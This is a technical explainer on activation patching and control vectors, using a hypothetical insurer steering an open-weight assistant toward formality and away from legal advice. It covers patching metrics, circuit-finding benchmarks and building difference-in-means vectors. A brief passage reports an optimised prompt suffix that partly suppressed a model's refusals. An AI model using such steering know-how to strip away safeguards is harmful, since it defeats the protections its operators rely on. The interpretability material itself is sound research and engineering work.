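# Activation patching and control vectors for steering language models in production

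## What the two interventions change inside a transformer

Activation patching and control vectors change a language model's output by changing the numbers it computes during inference. Neither changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Changing outputs this way, without retraining, is called steering. In activation patching, an engineer copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and observes how the output changes, mostly to find out which part of the network computes a behaviour. A control vector, called a steering vector in much of the literature, is a fixed list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal state to push the text toward a property such as politeness or a positive tone.

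Suppose an insurance company runs a customer assistant on an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters. The assistant must stay formal whatever the customer's tone, and it must decline requests for legal advice. It usually does both, but it turns chatty with chatty customers and occasionally explains how to sue a landlord. The company could rewrite its prompt or fine-tune the model, and it may well end up doing one of those. It could also try to correct the behaviour by changing the model's activations as it runs.

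### One token's path through the model

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it receives the message "Can I sue my landlord over the burst pipe?", the model first looks up each token's list of numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers, based on the widely copied LLaMA design. The insurer's model can have the same dimensions.

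That list is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every later part of the network adds. Each layer makes two additions. An attention block takes in the streams of the token itself and of all the tokens before it, weighs them, and adds the resulting mixture to the current token's stream. An MLP block, a small feed-forward network, then takes in the current token's stream alone and adds its own result. Write h(l, i) for the activation at layer l and position i, meaning the residual stream of token i just after layer l has made its additions. Then

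h(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + a + m

where a is what the attention block computes from h(l−1, 1) up to h(l−1, i), and m is what the MLP block computes from h(l−1, i) + a. Modern models also rescale the vector before each block takes it in, but only the block gets the rescaled copy. The running sum stays as it was.

After layer 32, the unembedding matrix turns the last token's stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token, such as "Unfortunately", and the procedure repeats with that token added to the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this account in full and shows that, if we ignore the last rescaling, the final scores are a sum of separate contributions from every attention head and every MLP block.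 This follows because the stream is itself a sum and the unembedding is linear.

### Replacing an activation, or adding to it

Both interventions act on h(l, i), at a layer and a position that the engineer picks.

Activation patching: h(l, i) ← h′(l, i)

Control vector: h(l, i) ← h(l, i) + αv

Here h′(l, i) is the activation at the corresponding place in a different run, v is the control vector, with as many entries as the stream has, and α is its strength. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, a software framework for steering, give the second formula as the basic form of the method: a positive α pushes toward the property and a negative one pushes away from it. (Engineers also patch smaller pieces than the whole stream, such as the output of one attention head.)

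Suppose h has three entries, (2, −1, 0.5). Patching in the activation (0, 4, 1) from another run replaces all of h. Adding the control vector (0, 1, 0) at strength 3 gives (2, 2, 0.5), which keeps most of what the model had computed about this text.

Patching h′ over h adds a vector to h, just as steering with a control vector does. The added vector is the difference h′ − h, at strength 1. This difference is specific to one pair of runs and contains everything that set the two texts apart up to that point. A control vector is meant to keep only the part related to the property and to be usable on any text.

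This determines what each intervention is good for. To patch, the insurer's engineer needs a second run that closely matches the first. "Can I bill my insurer over the burst pipe?" would work because it has the same number of words as the lawsuit prompt and is a question the assistant should help with. She copies the activation at one layer and one position from the lawsuit run into the billing run, lets the model finish, and checks whether the reply has moved from "Certainly" toward "Unfortunately". Repeating this for many layers and positions gives her a map of where the difference between the two replies arises, but only for those two sentences. In production, a customer also sends only one message, so there is no second run to copy from. Patching is therefore mainly an offline diagnostic.

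A control vector takes some work to build, but using it then requires only one vector addition per token at each layer where the engineer applies it. Its 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, take up about 8 kilobytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model. However, the vector has the same effect whatever the input, which can be a problem. A formal register suits every reply the insurer sends, but a constant push toward declining would make the model turn away people with ordinary claims. The rule about legal advice therefore calls for conditional steering, in which the software adds the vector only when a test on the request comes out positive.

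### How far one addition travels

Suppose the engineer adds αv to a single token at layer 15. Later blocks may add something that cancels part of the stream, but they don't erase it, so αv stays in the running sum until the unembedding. Along this direct path, αv raises or lowers each candidate token's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the text, apart from the final rescaling. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares such vectors to "virtual bias terms".

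The vector v also affects the output indirectly. Each of the 17 layers after layer 15 has an attention block and an MLP block, and all 34 blocks now compute from a changed residual stream. This changes what they add to the stream, by an amount that depends on the text. Engineers can't work out this change by looking at v, so they have to test a control vector to learn its effect.

The change also affects later tokens, because from layer 16 on, the attention blocks at every later position take in the altered stream. It cannot affect earlier tokens, since attention takes in only the current and earlier positions. Once the change alters an output token, that token becomes part of the input for every later position, starting at the embedding.

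In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) worked with the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. For each of a set of target sentences, they used gradient descent to find a vector that would make the frozen model produce that sentence. When they added the vector in the attention block of layer 6, at the first time step only, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, scoring 99.80 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target. When they added a vector just before the unembedding, at every time step, the score was 6.72. A vector added there can affect the output only directly, and they suggest that the model has too little capacity left above that point. The experiment shows how much an addition in mid-network can transmit. But GPT-2 is tiny by present standards and each vector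 served one sentence, so the result is little evidence of how well a reusable vector for formality would work.

### The assumption that properties have directions

Adding the same vector v for every input makes sense only if the property shifts activations in about the same direction whatever the text is about. This is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. In word vectors, for example, the difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman", so a single vector can represent the change of gender. The insurer assumes that changing a message from casual to formal likewise shifts activations in much the same way whether the message is about a burst pipe or a stolen bicycle.

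*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the hypothesis as the basis of the method and separates a strong form, in which all or nearly all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form looks false because some features, such as days of the week, seem to lie on a circle. The insurer needs only the weak form, as long as formality is one of the features that are directions.

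Researchers disagree about how reassuring this evidence is. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) judges the experimental support for linear directions to be overwhelming, but warns that networks pack many features into overlapping parts of the space, which is called superposition. A direction estimated from a limited set of examples can therefore pick up whatever else varied along with the property. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) takes the overlap as a reason to doubt that anyone can control concepts independently. Three unrelated concepts cannot all be at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so changing one inevitably changes another. A stream of 4,096 numbers has room for at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly tracks many more properties than that. When the insurer steers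 its model toward formality, the replies may also become somewhat colder.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 447 papers that used the term in 2025, and they think the question of whether the hypothesis is true is badly posed. On their account, a claim about linearity is well defined only for a given model, a given place in it, a given feature and a given set of inputs. They give the example of a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, did poorly (62–75%) at telling black stones from white. When the researchers redefined the feature as "my stone" against "your stone" and trained the probes on that, accuracy rose to 99%.

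Lee and colleagues distinguish between two claims that papers often conflate. The first is that a property can be read linearly from the activations, which a probe can establish. The second is that the model uses that representation to produce its output, which only an intervention can establish. Control vectors depend on the second claim. The theoretical arguments for linearity apply to the last layer, but experiments keep finding that interventions work best in the middle layers, and researchers have not settled on an explanation for this difference.

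If this is right, as it seems to be, a published direction for sentiment in another model gives the insurer little evidence. The insurer needs the hypothesis to hold for formality in its own model, at the layer it plans to use, on the messages its customers send. It may well hold only roughly there, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that partial satisfaction of the hypothesis is often enough for steering.

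### Where the methods came from

Patching is the older of the two. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted a technique from causal inference that separates a drug's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate, such as the aspirin patients take for headaches the drug causes. They treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediates. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" 3.1%; with "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt, set an internal component to the value it had taken in the "man" run, and measured how far the odds moved. A small part of the network accounted for much of the effect. Control vectors developed in stages. Subramani and colleagues ran a separate optimisation to find the vector for each sentence.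 They also averaged the vectors for 100 Yelp sentences of each sentiment, and the difference between the two averages gave an offset that could flip the sentiment of other sentences. Turner and colleagues dropped the optimisation. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled result while the model continued "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Later the same year, *Representation Engineering* by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) expanded this approach into a research programme that covered honesty, power-seeking and many other topics, and paired methods for controlling representations with methods for reading them. The additive formula has remained in use, and Xu and colleagues' contribution two years later was largely to make it run fast.

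### Who can make these changes

Both interventions require access to a model's activations while it runs, so that they can be changed. Customers of a hosted model normally don't have this access, because the provider only accepts and returns text. *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception in a game between AI agents, therefore had to use a self-hosted model for steering. It ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on a single GPU with a hook at layer 32. A hook is a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes and can change that layer's output. Callers used the steered model like any other model endpoint and selected a strength of 0, 12, 24 or 36 through the model's name.

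Steering a model in production takes more than access to its weights. Companies usually run a model for many users at once through a serving engine such as vLLM, and Xu and colleagues describe the wrappers and hooks that steering typically requires as a significant engineering barrier. Their framework is meant to lower that barrier, as is *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in that lets each request set its own vector, layers and strength.

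People without the hardware have two alternatives. *NNsight and NDIF* presents a shared service that keeps large open-weight models loaded and runs researchers' interventions on them remotely, which suits patching experiments better than a customer assistant. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) replaces the vector with a prompt suffix, optimised to produce nearly the same activations. The suffix imitated the vector almost perfectly for making a model answer in German. For suppressing refusals, it succeeded only partly on the stricter of two measures. Finding such a suffix still requires access to some model's internals, though using it doesn't.

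The insurer's engineer has the weights on her own machines, so she can start activation patching this afternoon. To use a control vector on live traffic, she would also have to change the serving engine.

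## Using activation patching to find where a behaviour is computed

When the insurer's model declines a request for legal advice, some part of the network has identified the request as legal, and some later part has used that to produce the word "Unfortunately". The engineer can use activation patching to look for those parts one activation at a time.

### One pair of prompts, one site at a time

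She starts with a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. In the insurer's pair, "Can I sue my landlord over the burst pipe?" is the clean prompt and "Can I bill my insurer over the burst pipe?" is the corrupted one. The two need the same number of tokens, not just the same number of words, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. If the tokenizer splits "insurer" in two and leaves "landlord" whole, every later position shifts by one and she would copy the activation for "the" onto "over", so she would have to pick another noun.

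Patching can only find parts of the model that treat the two prompts differently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals the parts that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation reveals the parts that handle the language. They advise starting with narrow changes and using more than one kind of corruption. The insurer's pair changes both the verb and the noun, so a strong result could come from "sue", "landlord" or both. The engineer will want a second pair that changes only the verb.

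The experiment itself takes three kinds of run, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out:

1. Run the clean prompt and cache its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one activation with its cached counterpart, let the rest of the network compute as usual, and record the output.

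She repeats the third run for every site she wants to test. She can skip the activations at "Can" and "I", since the two prompts are identical up to that point. If every other word and the question mark are single tokens, that leaves eight positions in each of 32 layers, or 256 patched runs, plus more for the fixed tokens that the chat format adds at the end.

To score each run she can use the logit difference, here the model's score for "Unfortunately" as the first token of its reply minus its score for "Certainly". She then expresses each result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

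restored effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run, and patching one activation into the corrupted run raises it to 2.2. The restored effect is (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.8, so patching this activation restores 80% of the gap between the two runs.

Some cells in the resulting map would score 1.0 for any behaviour. After the last layer, the final token's stream alone determines the next token, so patching it fully restores the clean output. Restoring both changed words at the embedding recreates the clean prompt. The useful information is in the layers between, where the effect moves from "sue" and "landlord" to the end of the prompt.

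She then narrows the search. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching the whole residual stream first, then the outputs of single attention and MLP blocks, then single attention heads, the units within an attention block that each combine information from earlier tokens in their own way. She also needs more than one pair of sentences to make a reliable map. *Weight Patching* (2026), which localised instruction-following in Llama models of 8 and 13 billion parameters, found that the maps stopped changing meaningfully after roughly 50 samples.

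### Denoising and noising

Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one is called denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies in the other direction, from the billing run into the lawsuit run, and tests whether the activation is necessary for the refusal. The formula stays the same, but the score starts at 1 and falls. If noising a site lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0, the score is 0.25, which means the patch removed three quarters of the effect.

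Noising and denoising can find different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small invented circuit. In it, component A responds to "sue", component B responds to "landlord", and component C produces a refusal only if both are active. If the engineer denoises A alone, B still has its activation from the billing prompt, so the model doesn't refuse. Denoising B alone fails for the same reason, so denoising finds only C. Noising finds all three, because noising any one of them stops the refusal.

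Now suppose that either A or B is enough to trigger C. Denoising finds all three components, but noising A or B alone has no effect because the other still triggers C. An engineer wouldn't know in advance which kind of circuit she had, so she could miss most of it if she ran only one of the two experiments.

A high denoising score is also easy to over-interpret. It shows that the information passes through a component, but that component's activation may depend on a long chain of earlier computation. Patching in C's cached activation restores the refusal in both circuits because the activation comes from a run in which A and B had already computed their outputs.

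Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking a finished hypothesis by noising everything outside the supposed circuit at once, across a wide range of prompts, and seeing whether the model still refuses. Even if it does, the result holds only for the kinds of prompt tested.

### How the choice of metric and corruption changes the map

Probability is the most intuitive alternative to the logit difference, but it is a poor metric because it depends exponentially on the logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Another alternative, KL divergence, compares the model's whole next-token distribution with that of the clean run. It suits behaviours that no pair of tokens captures, but it also picks up unrelated changes.

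Zhang and Nanda measured how much these choices matter. One of their tests used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behaviour to a set of attention heads, including two that make the correct name less likely. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and patched heads one at a time, they detected both of these heads using logit difference or KL divergence, but only one using probability. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompt, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03, which was about their detection threshold. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names instead, the probability started at 0.0005 and they detected neither head with it, though they still detected both with logit difference.

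The metric also changed how much the last token of the subject (the end of "Eiffel Tower", for example) stood out. In factual prompts given to GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that this token had 4.33 times the effect of the subject's middle tokens when scored by probability, but 1.22 times when scored by logit difference. Someone choosing a token position from the probability scores would be far more confident than someone using logit differences.

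They recommend the logit difference, and so do Heimersheim and Nanda, who warn that, because it is a difference, it can rise when a patch merely damages the model. Suppose "Certainly" has a logit of 10 and "Unfortunately" has a logit of 9, and a damaging patch lowers both to 5. The logit difference goes from −1 to 0, which would count as restoring a quarter of the refusal on the scale above. The engineer should check the two logits separately before trusting the result.

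The method of corrupting the prompt matters as much. Many early experiments added large random numbers, called Gaussian noise, to the embeddings of the key words, which avoids having to find a matching second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with token replacement, which swaps in similar words, as the insurer's pair does. When they patched the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL to study factual recall, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while the peak with token replacement was barely visible. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times lower with token replacement.

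Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise creates internal states that ordinary text never produces, so the model's mechanisms stop working normally. In the sentences about John and Mary, certain heads copy a name to the output. On clean prompts these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average, but under noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally steer them recovered the full logit difference after token replacement (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). They call this evidence tentative, and for some arithmetic tasks token replacement gave the sharper peak. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and they tested only denoising. Still, the insurer can easily write matching sentences, so it has no reason to use noise.

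### Paths, gradients and what they cost

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it. If head A and a later head B both matter, the engineer can't tell from patching each head whether A works through B or acts on the output directly while B amplifies the result. Path patching distinguishes these cases by letting the change in A reach only B and holding all other routes at their original values.

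This precision requires many runs. An 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and patching them one at a time takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt pair, plus the two unpatched runs. The same model has more than 500,000 pairs of an earlier head A and a later head B. A straightforward implementation of path patching needs two forward passes for each of these pairs, one to compute what B receives from the changed A and one to carry B's new output through to the end. That makes more than a million passes per prompt pair, so in practice researchers test only paths between components they already suspect.

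Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which gives the change in the metric for a tiny change in each number of an activation. For every site,

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the activations differ by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.3), the estimate is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. The engineer needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the corrupted one, the pass that computes gradients. This gives her the estimates for all sites together, and the same idea works for the connections between them.

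The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly as one activation turns into the other, which is often false. A common correction, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. Five steps take about five forward and five backward passes. A more thorough version takes the steps separately for each layer, so it needs about 160 of each in a 32-layer model.

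Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, compared how well they find circuits. They had each method rank the parts of a model, kept only the top-ranked parts at ten sizes from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and replaced the activations elsewhere with those from a different prompt. Their score measures how far the logit difference of what remained departed from the full model's. Zero is perfect. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B, which is about the size of the insurer's model:

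| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Connections, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Connections, integrated gradients over activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

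Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across models and tasks. All the methods did worse on science questions than on the artificial tasks that researchers have studied for years, and a customer's question about a tenancy is presumably more like the science questions. Whole components scored poorly partly because of the scoring rules, which count all of a component's outgoing connections against any method that includes it.

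Exact patching of every connection was too slow for the larger models. It came first for the names task on GPT-2, but on the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 it did worse than plain attribution patching on the same task (0.49 against 0.16, where lower is better). Mueller and colleagues think this may be because limited compute forced them to use fewer examples for exact patching. Exact patching also tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many change together. For the insurer, it seems sensible to run a fast estimate over many prompts first, then use exact patching on the leading candidates.

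*MIB* also tests methods that look for a concept inside a single activation. The best was distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions so that patching only along them changes one variable and leaves the others alone. Patching a whole activation changes all the variables it carries. In multiple-choice questions on Llama-3.1 8B, patching the whole activation transferred the answer itself with 100% success at the best layer. It transferred the answer's position in the list with 69% success at the best layer, compared with 93% for the trained directions.

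### Carrying a task from one prompt to another

Researchers have also used patching to steer models. A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given "dog → perro, cat → gato", for instance, it can translate the next word into Spanish. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took the activation at the last token of such a prompt and patched it into a prompt with a new word and no examples. The model still performed the task, and they called the activation a task vector.

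Todd, Li and colleagues introduced function vectors in the same year. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, describe how they built theirs. They wrote prompts with ten correct examples and matching prompts in which they had shuffled the answers, so that "dog" might go with "gato". They patched attention heads from the correct prompts into the shuffled ones and selected the heads that best restored the right answer. Then they averaged the outputs of those heads over 45 correct prompts, converted the result into a residual-stream vector, and added it at one layer. Patching chooses the heads, but what goes into the new prompt is a control vector. (Whether function and task vectors work reliably is a separate matter, which a replication on 36 models has since examined.)

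*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors work best at the same layers that activation patching identifies, so patching may help in choosing a layer to steer. However, Shih and colleagues found that a function vector can work without closely imitating a patch. They tested one task each in a Qwen and a Llama model, and compared each intervention with the gain from patching the last token at the chosen layer and every later layer. Patching that token at the chosen layer alone produced less than 2% of this gain, while the function vectors produced 54% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Those vectors were respectively 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference between the two runs used for patching, and scaling them down to the size of that difference almost eliminated their effect.

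This seems to conflict with the success of task vectors, which also patch one token at one layer. A likely reason is that the shuffled examples are still in the prompt, so attention blocks in later layers keep copying the wrong pairings back to the last token. A prompt without examples has no wrong pairings to interfere with the patch. The insurer's case is closer to the shuffled prompts, since the customer's words stay in the context throughout the reply.

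In Qwen, three other structured vectors of the same size worked about as well as the right one, or better, so a large enough vector could change the answer without encoding the task. In Llama, only the right vector had much effect.

Shih and colleagues also give an example of an edit that changes something the model goes on to use. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a series of moves and write the state down after each one. They then changed the stored state inside the network and left the written text alone. In the two versions of the task, the model applied its next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. They could tell a changed state from a forced answer because they knew the rule by which the state should change, but nobody has such a rule for politeness or refusal.

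### Copying raw activations on live traffic

The insurer could try to use patching directly by copying an activation from a stored refusal whenever a customer asks for legal advice. Every request would then need a second run, which would roughly double the work of reading the prompt. Positions in the two prompts would also have to correspond. If a customer writes four rambling paragraphs about a neighbour's tree, no position in them matches "sue" in a ten-token question.

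A stored activation from the last token avoids both problems, since every prompt has a last token and the company only has to compute the activation once. But the activation still contains information about a landlord and a burst pipe, and patching it in overwrites the information about the tree, so the customer might get a refusal about the wrong dispute. If the engineer averages activations over many prompts to remove most of the prompt-specific content, and adds the result to the current activation instead of overwriting it, the patch becomes a control vector.

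### From location to intervention

If an engineer finds that the refusal signal passes through, say, layer 15, that layer is not necessarily the best place for her control vector. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a similar inference, that localization shows where to edit a model, and found almost no support for it.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, it used denoising to measure how much each layer's MLP block contributed. It then edited the fact at different layers with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP block. If denoising showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best where the denoising effect was strongest. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it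 was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the denoising results raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for the denoising results to predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because they got similar results with three other editing methods and with four other versions of the task, including erasing a fact. Denoising never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A strong enough edit at one layer could then override what the others add to the residual stream.

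These edits changed weights, whereas a control vector changes activations. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same gap in an earlier method that is much closer to steering. It makes a model more truthful by adding vectors at 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the ones where probes best separate true answers from false. When the vectors were computed from average activations, those heads did far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as training the whole model. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five matched whole-model training on their own.

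Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised a different problem in 2023, for patching along chosen directions within an activation. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for legal questions and 0 otherwise, but no later block uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary text, though a later block would produce a refusal if it were higher. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (0, 0). Patching the whole activation, or either entry alone, doesn't change the model's behaviour. But patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which makes the model refuse. The experiment appears to show that the model uses this direction to decide when to refuse, although it doesn't do so in ordinary text.

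In reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that reasonable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how the directions were trained and tested. They may be right about how often illusions occur, but the arithmetic still holds. If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, the engineer should distrust the location. She could still steer with that diagonal, because it makes the model refuse whatever role it normally plays.

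Redundancy can also make an important part look minor. Some models have backup heads that do little until another head fails, then take over its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss, so a noising experiment would show only about 30% of the original head's contribution. If a company tried to remove a behaviour by suppressing one head, backup heads could restore much of it in the same way.

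Several experiments show that location matters for steering. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that Gemma2-9B-it averaged 83.96% accuracy on commonsense and mathematics questions when steered at selected sites, and 79.08% when steered at random ones. *COMPASS* (2026) compares ways of choosing which heads to steer for mathematical reasoning. Steering the heads from which a probe could best read whether the answer was correct gave little or no improvement and sometimes did harm. Steering heads chosen for their causal effect on the next token's logits improved accuracy in all three models tested.

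*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) comes closest to reconciling the two sets of results, although it concerns models that generate audio. Activation steering worked better when it was restricted to the layers found by patching. The same restriction made a weight-changing method work considerably worse, which fits what Hase and colleagues saw.

Wang and Veitch found that location mattered when they used simple averaged vectors and largely stopped mattering when they optimised the edit. The insurer plans to use a simple averaged vector, so it should expect the choice of layer to matter. Patching is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist of layers, but it can't replace testing the vector itself at each candidate layer.

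Patching should give the engineer useful results for the rule about legal advice, because the first token of the reply often shows whether the model is refusing. If the signal moves from the customer's words to the end of the prompt between layers 12 and 18, for example, she knows where to begin the sweep and where a trigger for conditional steering might detect it. She can also study failures by taking a question that the model wrongly answered and patching in activations from a similar one that it declined, to find the layer at which the two begin to differ. If they differ early, the model probably never represented the question as legal, and a trigger that relies on the same signal would miss it too.

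Patching works less well for the formal register. No single token decides whether a reply is formal, and the same complaint written in chatty and in formal English will rarely have the same number of tokens. She could compare "Dear" with "Hey" as the first word, but that would only locate where the model chooses the greeting, and the reply may still turn chatty later. For either rule, patching doesn't give her a control vector or show how strongly to apply one and what else it would change.

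## Building a control vector

To build a control vector for the formal register, the insurer's engineer first defines formality so that a grader can score it. She writes pairs of replies that differ only in formality, puts them into the model's chat format, and records activations at chosen tokens. She then computes a direction from these activations and checks whether it separates pairs she held out. The computation can be a single subtraction, and most mistakes happen in the steps before it.

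### Defining the property and writing the pairs

"Formal" is too vague to grade, so the engineer might write a rubric that gives 100 to a reply in full sentences with no contractions, slang or exclamation marks, and 0 to one that reads like a text message to a friend. Another language model can score replies against the rubric, once she has checked its scores against those given by a few colleagues. The rubric should also distinguish formality from related traits. "We decline to discuss this further" is both formal and rude, and if her examples are full of such replies, she'll build a vector for coldness.

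For a contrastive pair, she takes one customer message, such as "my bike got nicked last nite, what now??", and writes two replies to it. The formal one is "I am sorry to hear about your bicycle. Please inform the police and send us the crime number." The casual one is "Oh no, sorry about your bike! Just tell the police and ping us the crime number." Both replies apologise and give the same instructions at about the same length. The customer's message has to stay the same because, if she varied that instead, the vector would capture the difference between formal and casual customers, which wouldn't help her control the tone of replies to casual customers.

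Pairs can take other forms. For each of the Big Five personality traits, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 pairs of sentences matched for length, topic and syntax. Contrastive Activation Addition (Rimsky et al., 2024) uses multiple-choice questions. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that doesn't. Such pairs are easy to produce and score, but whole replies suit formality better because it concerns how the model writes.

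The insurer's engineer doesn't need many pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, comparing vectors built from small sets of multiple-choice pairs with a vector built from 500. It measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For most behaviours, the similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. When the prompts also contained an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and the answer letter was left off, ten pairs were enough to pass 0.95 in most cases. The instruction may account for some of that similarity, because if every positive prompt contains the same one, the differences between positive and negative prompts will be more alike. The engineer could write 200 pairs, build the vector from 150 and hold back 50.

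### Recording the activations

A chat model receives its input in a fixed format called the chat template, which marks where each message begins and who wrote it. The engineer should format every pair with the same template and system prompt (the standing instructions at the top) that the assistant uses in production, so that she measures the model under the same conditions in which she will steer it.

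Some evidence suggests that the format matters. The same thesis on unreliability built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt clearly beat the others on a common test prompt. A different format therefore gives a different direction, though not always a worse one. These prompts differed in content, not template markers, so the result is only indirect evidence about template mismatches. Still, using the right template takes no extra effort and removes one possible explanation if the vector fails.

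She then runs each finished conversation through the model in a single pass, which produces an activation for every token at every layer, and has to choose which tokens' activations to keep. At the last token of a prompt, the model is computing the answer letter, while at the letter itself it is predicting what comes next, usually a closing bracket. The thesis gives this as a likely reason why vectors recorded at the two positions have so little in common.

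For a register, the average over all tokens of the reply seems the best choice, because formality is spread through the reply and the vector will act on every token the model writes. In *Persona Matters*, a study of steered models that write and grade school answers, Wu and Henriksson (2026) computed this average and two alternatives taken from the prompt, and used the reply average for all seven of their traits, including politeness and humour. An engineer who wants the last token instead has to check which token that is, because it may be the template's end-of-message marker or, in a batch of texts of unequal length, a meaningless padding token.

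### Subtracting the averages

The most common way to compute the direction is difference-in-means: average the activations of the formal replies, average those of the casual replies, and subtract. Suppose that activations have three entries and the engineer has two pairs. The formal replies give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), which average (3, 1, 1). The casual replies give (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 2), which average (1, 0, 1). Then

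v = (3, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 1) = (2, 1, 0)

and the length, or norm, of v is √(4 + 1 + 0) = 2.236. The third entry ranges from 0 to 2, perhaps because it depends on the topic, but it does so equally on both sides and drops out.

Averaging the differences within the pairs, (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 0), gives the same v, so v doesn't depend on which formal reply she pairs with which casual one. She writes the replies in pairs to keep the two sides balanced in everything except formality.

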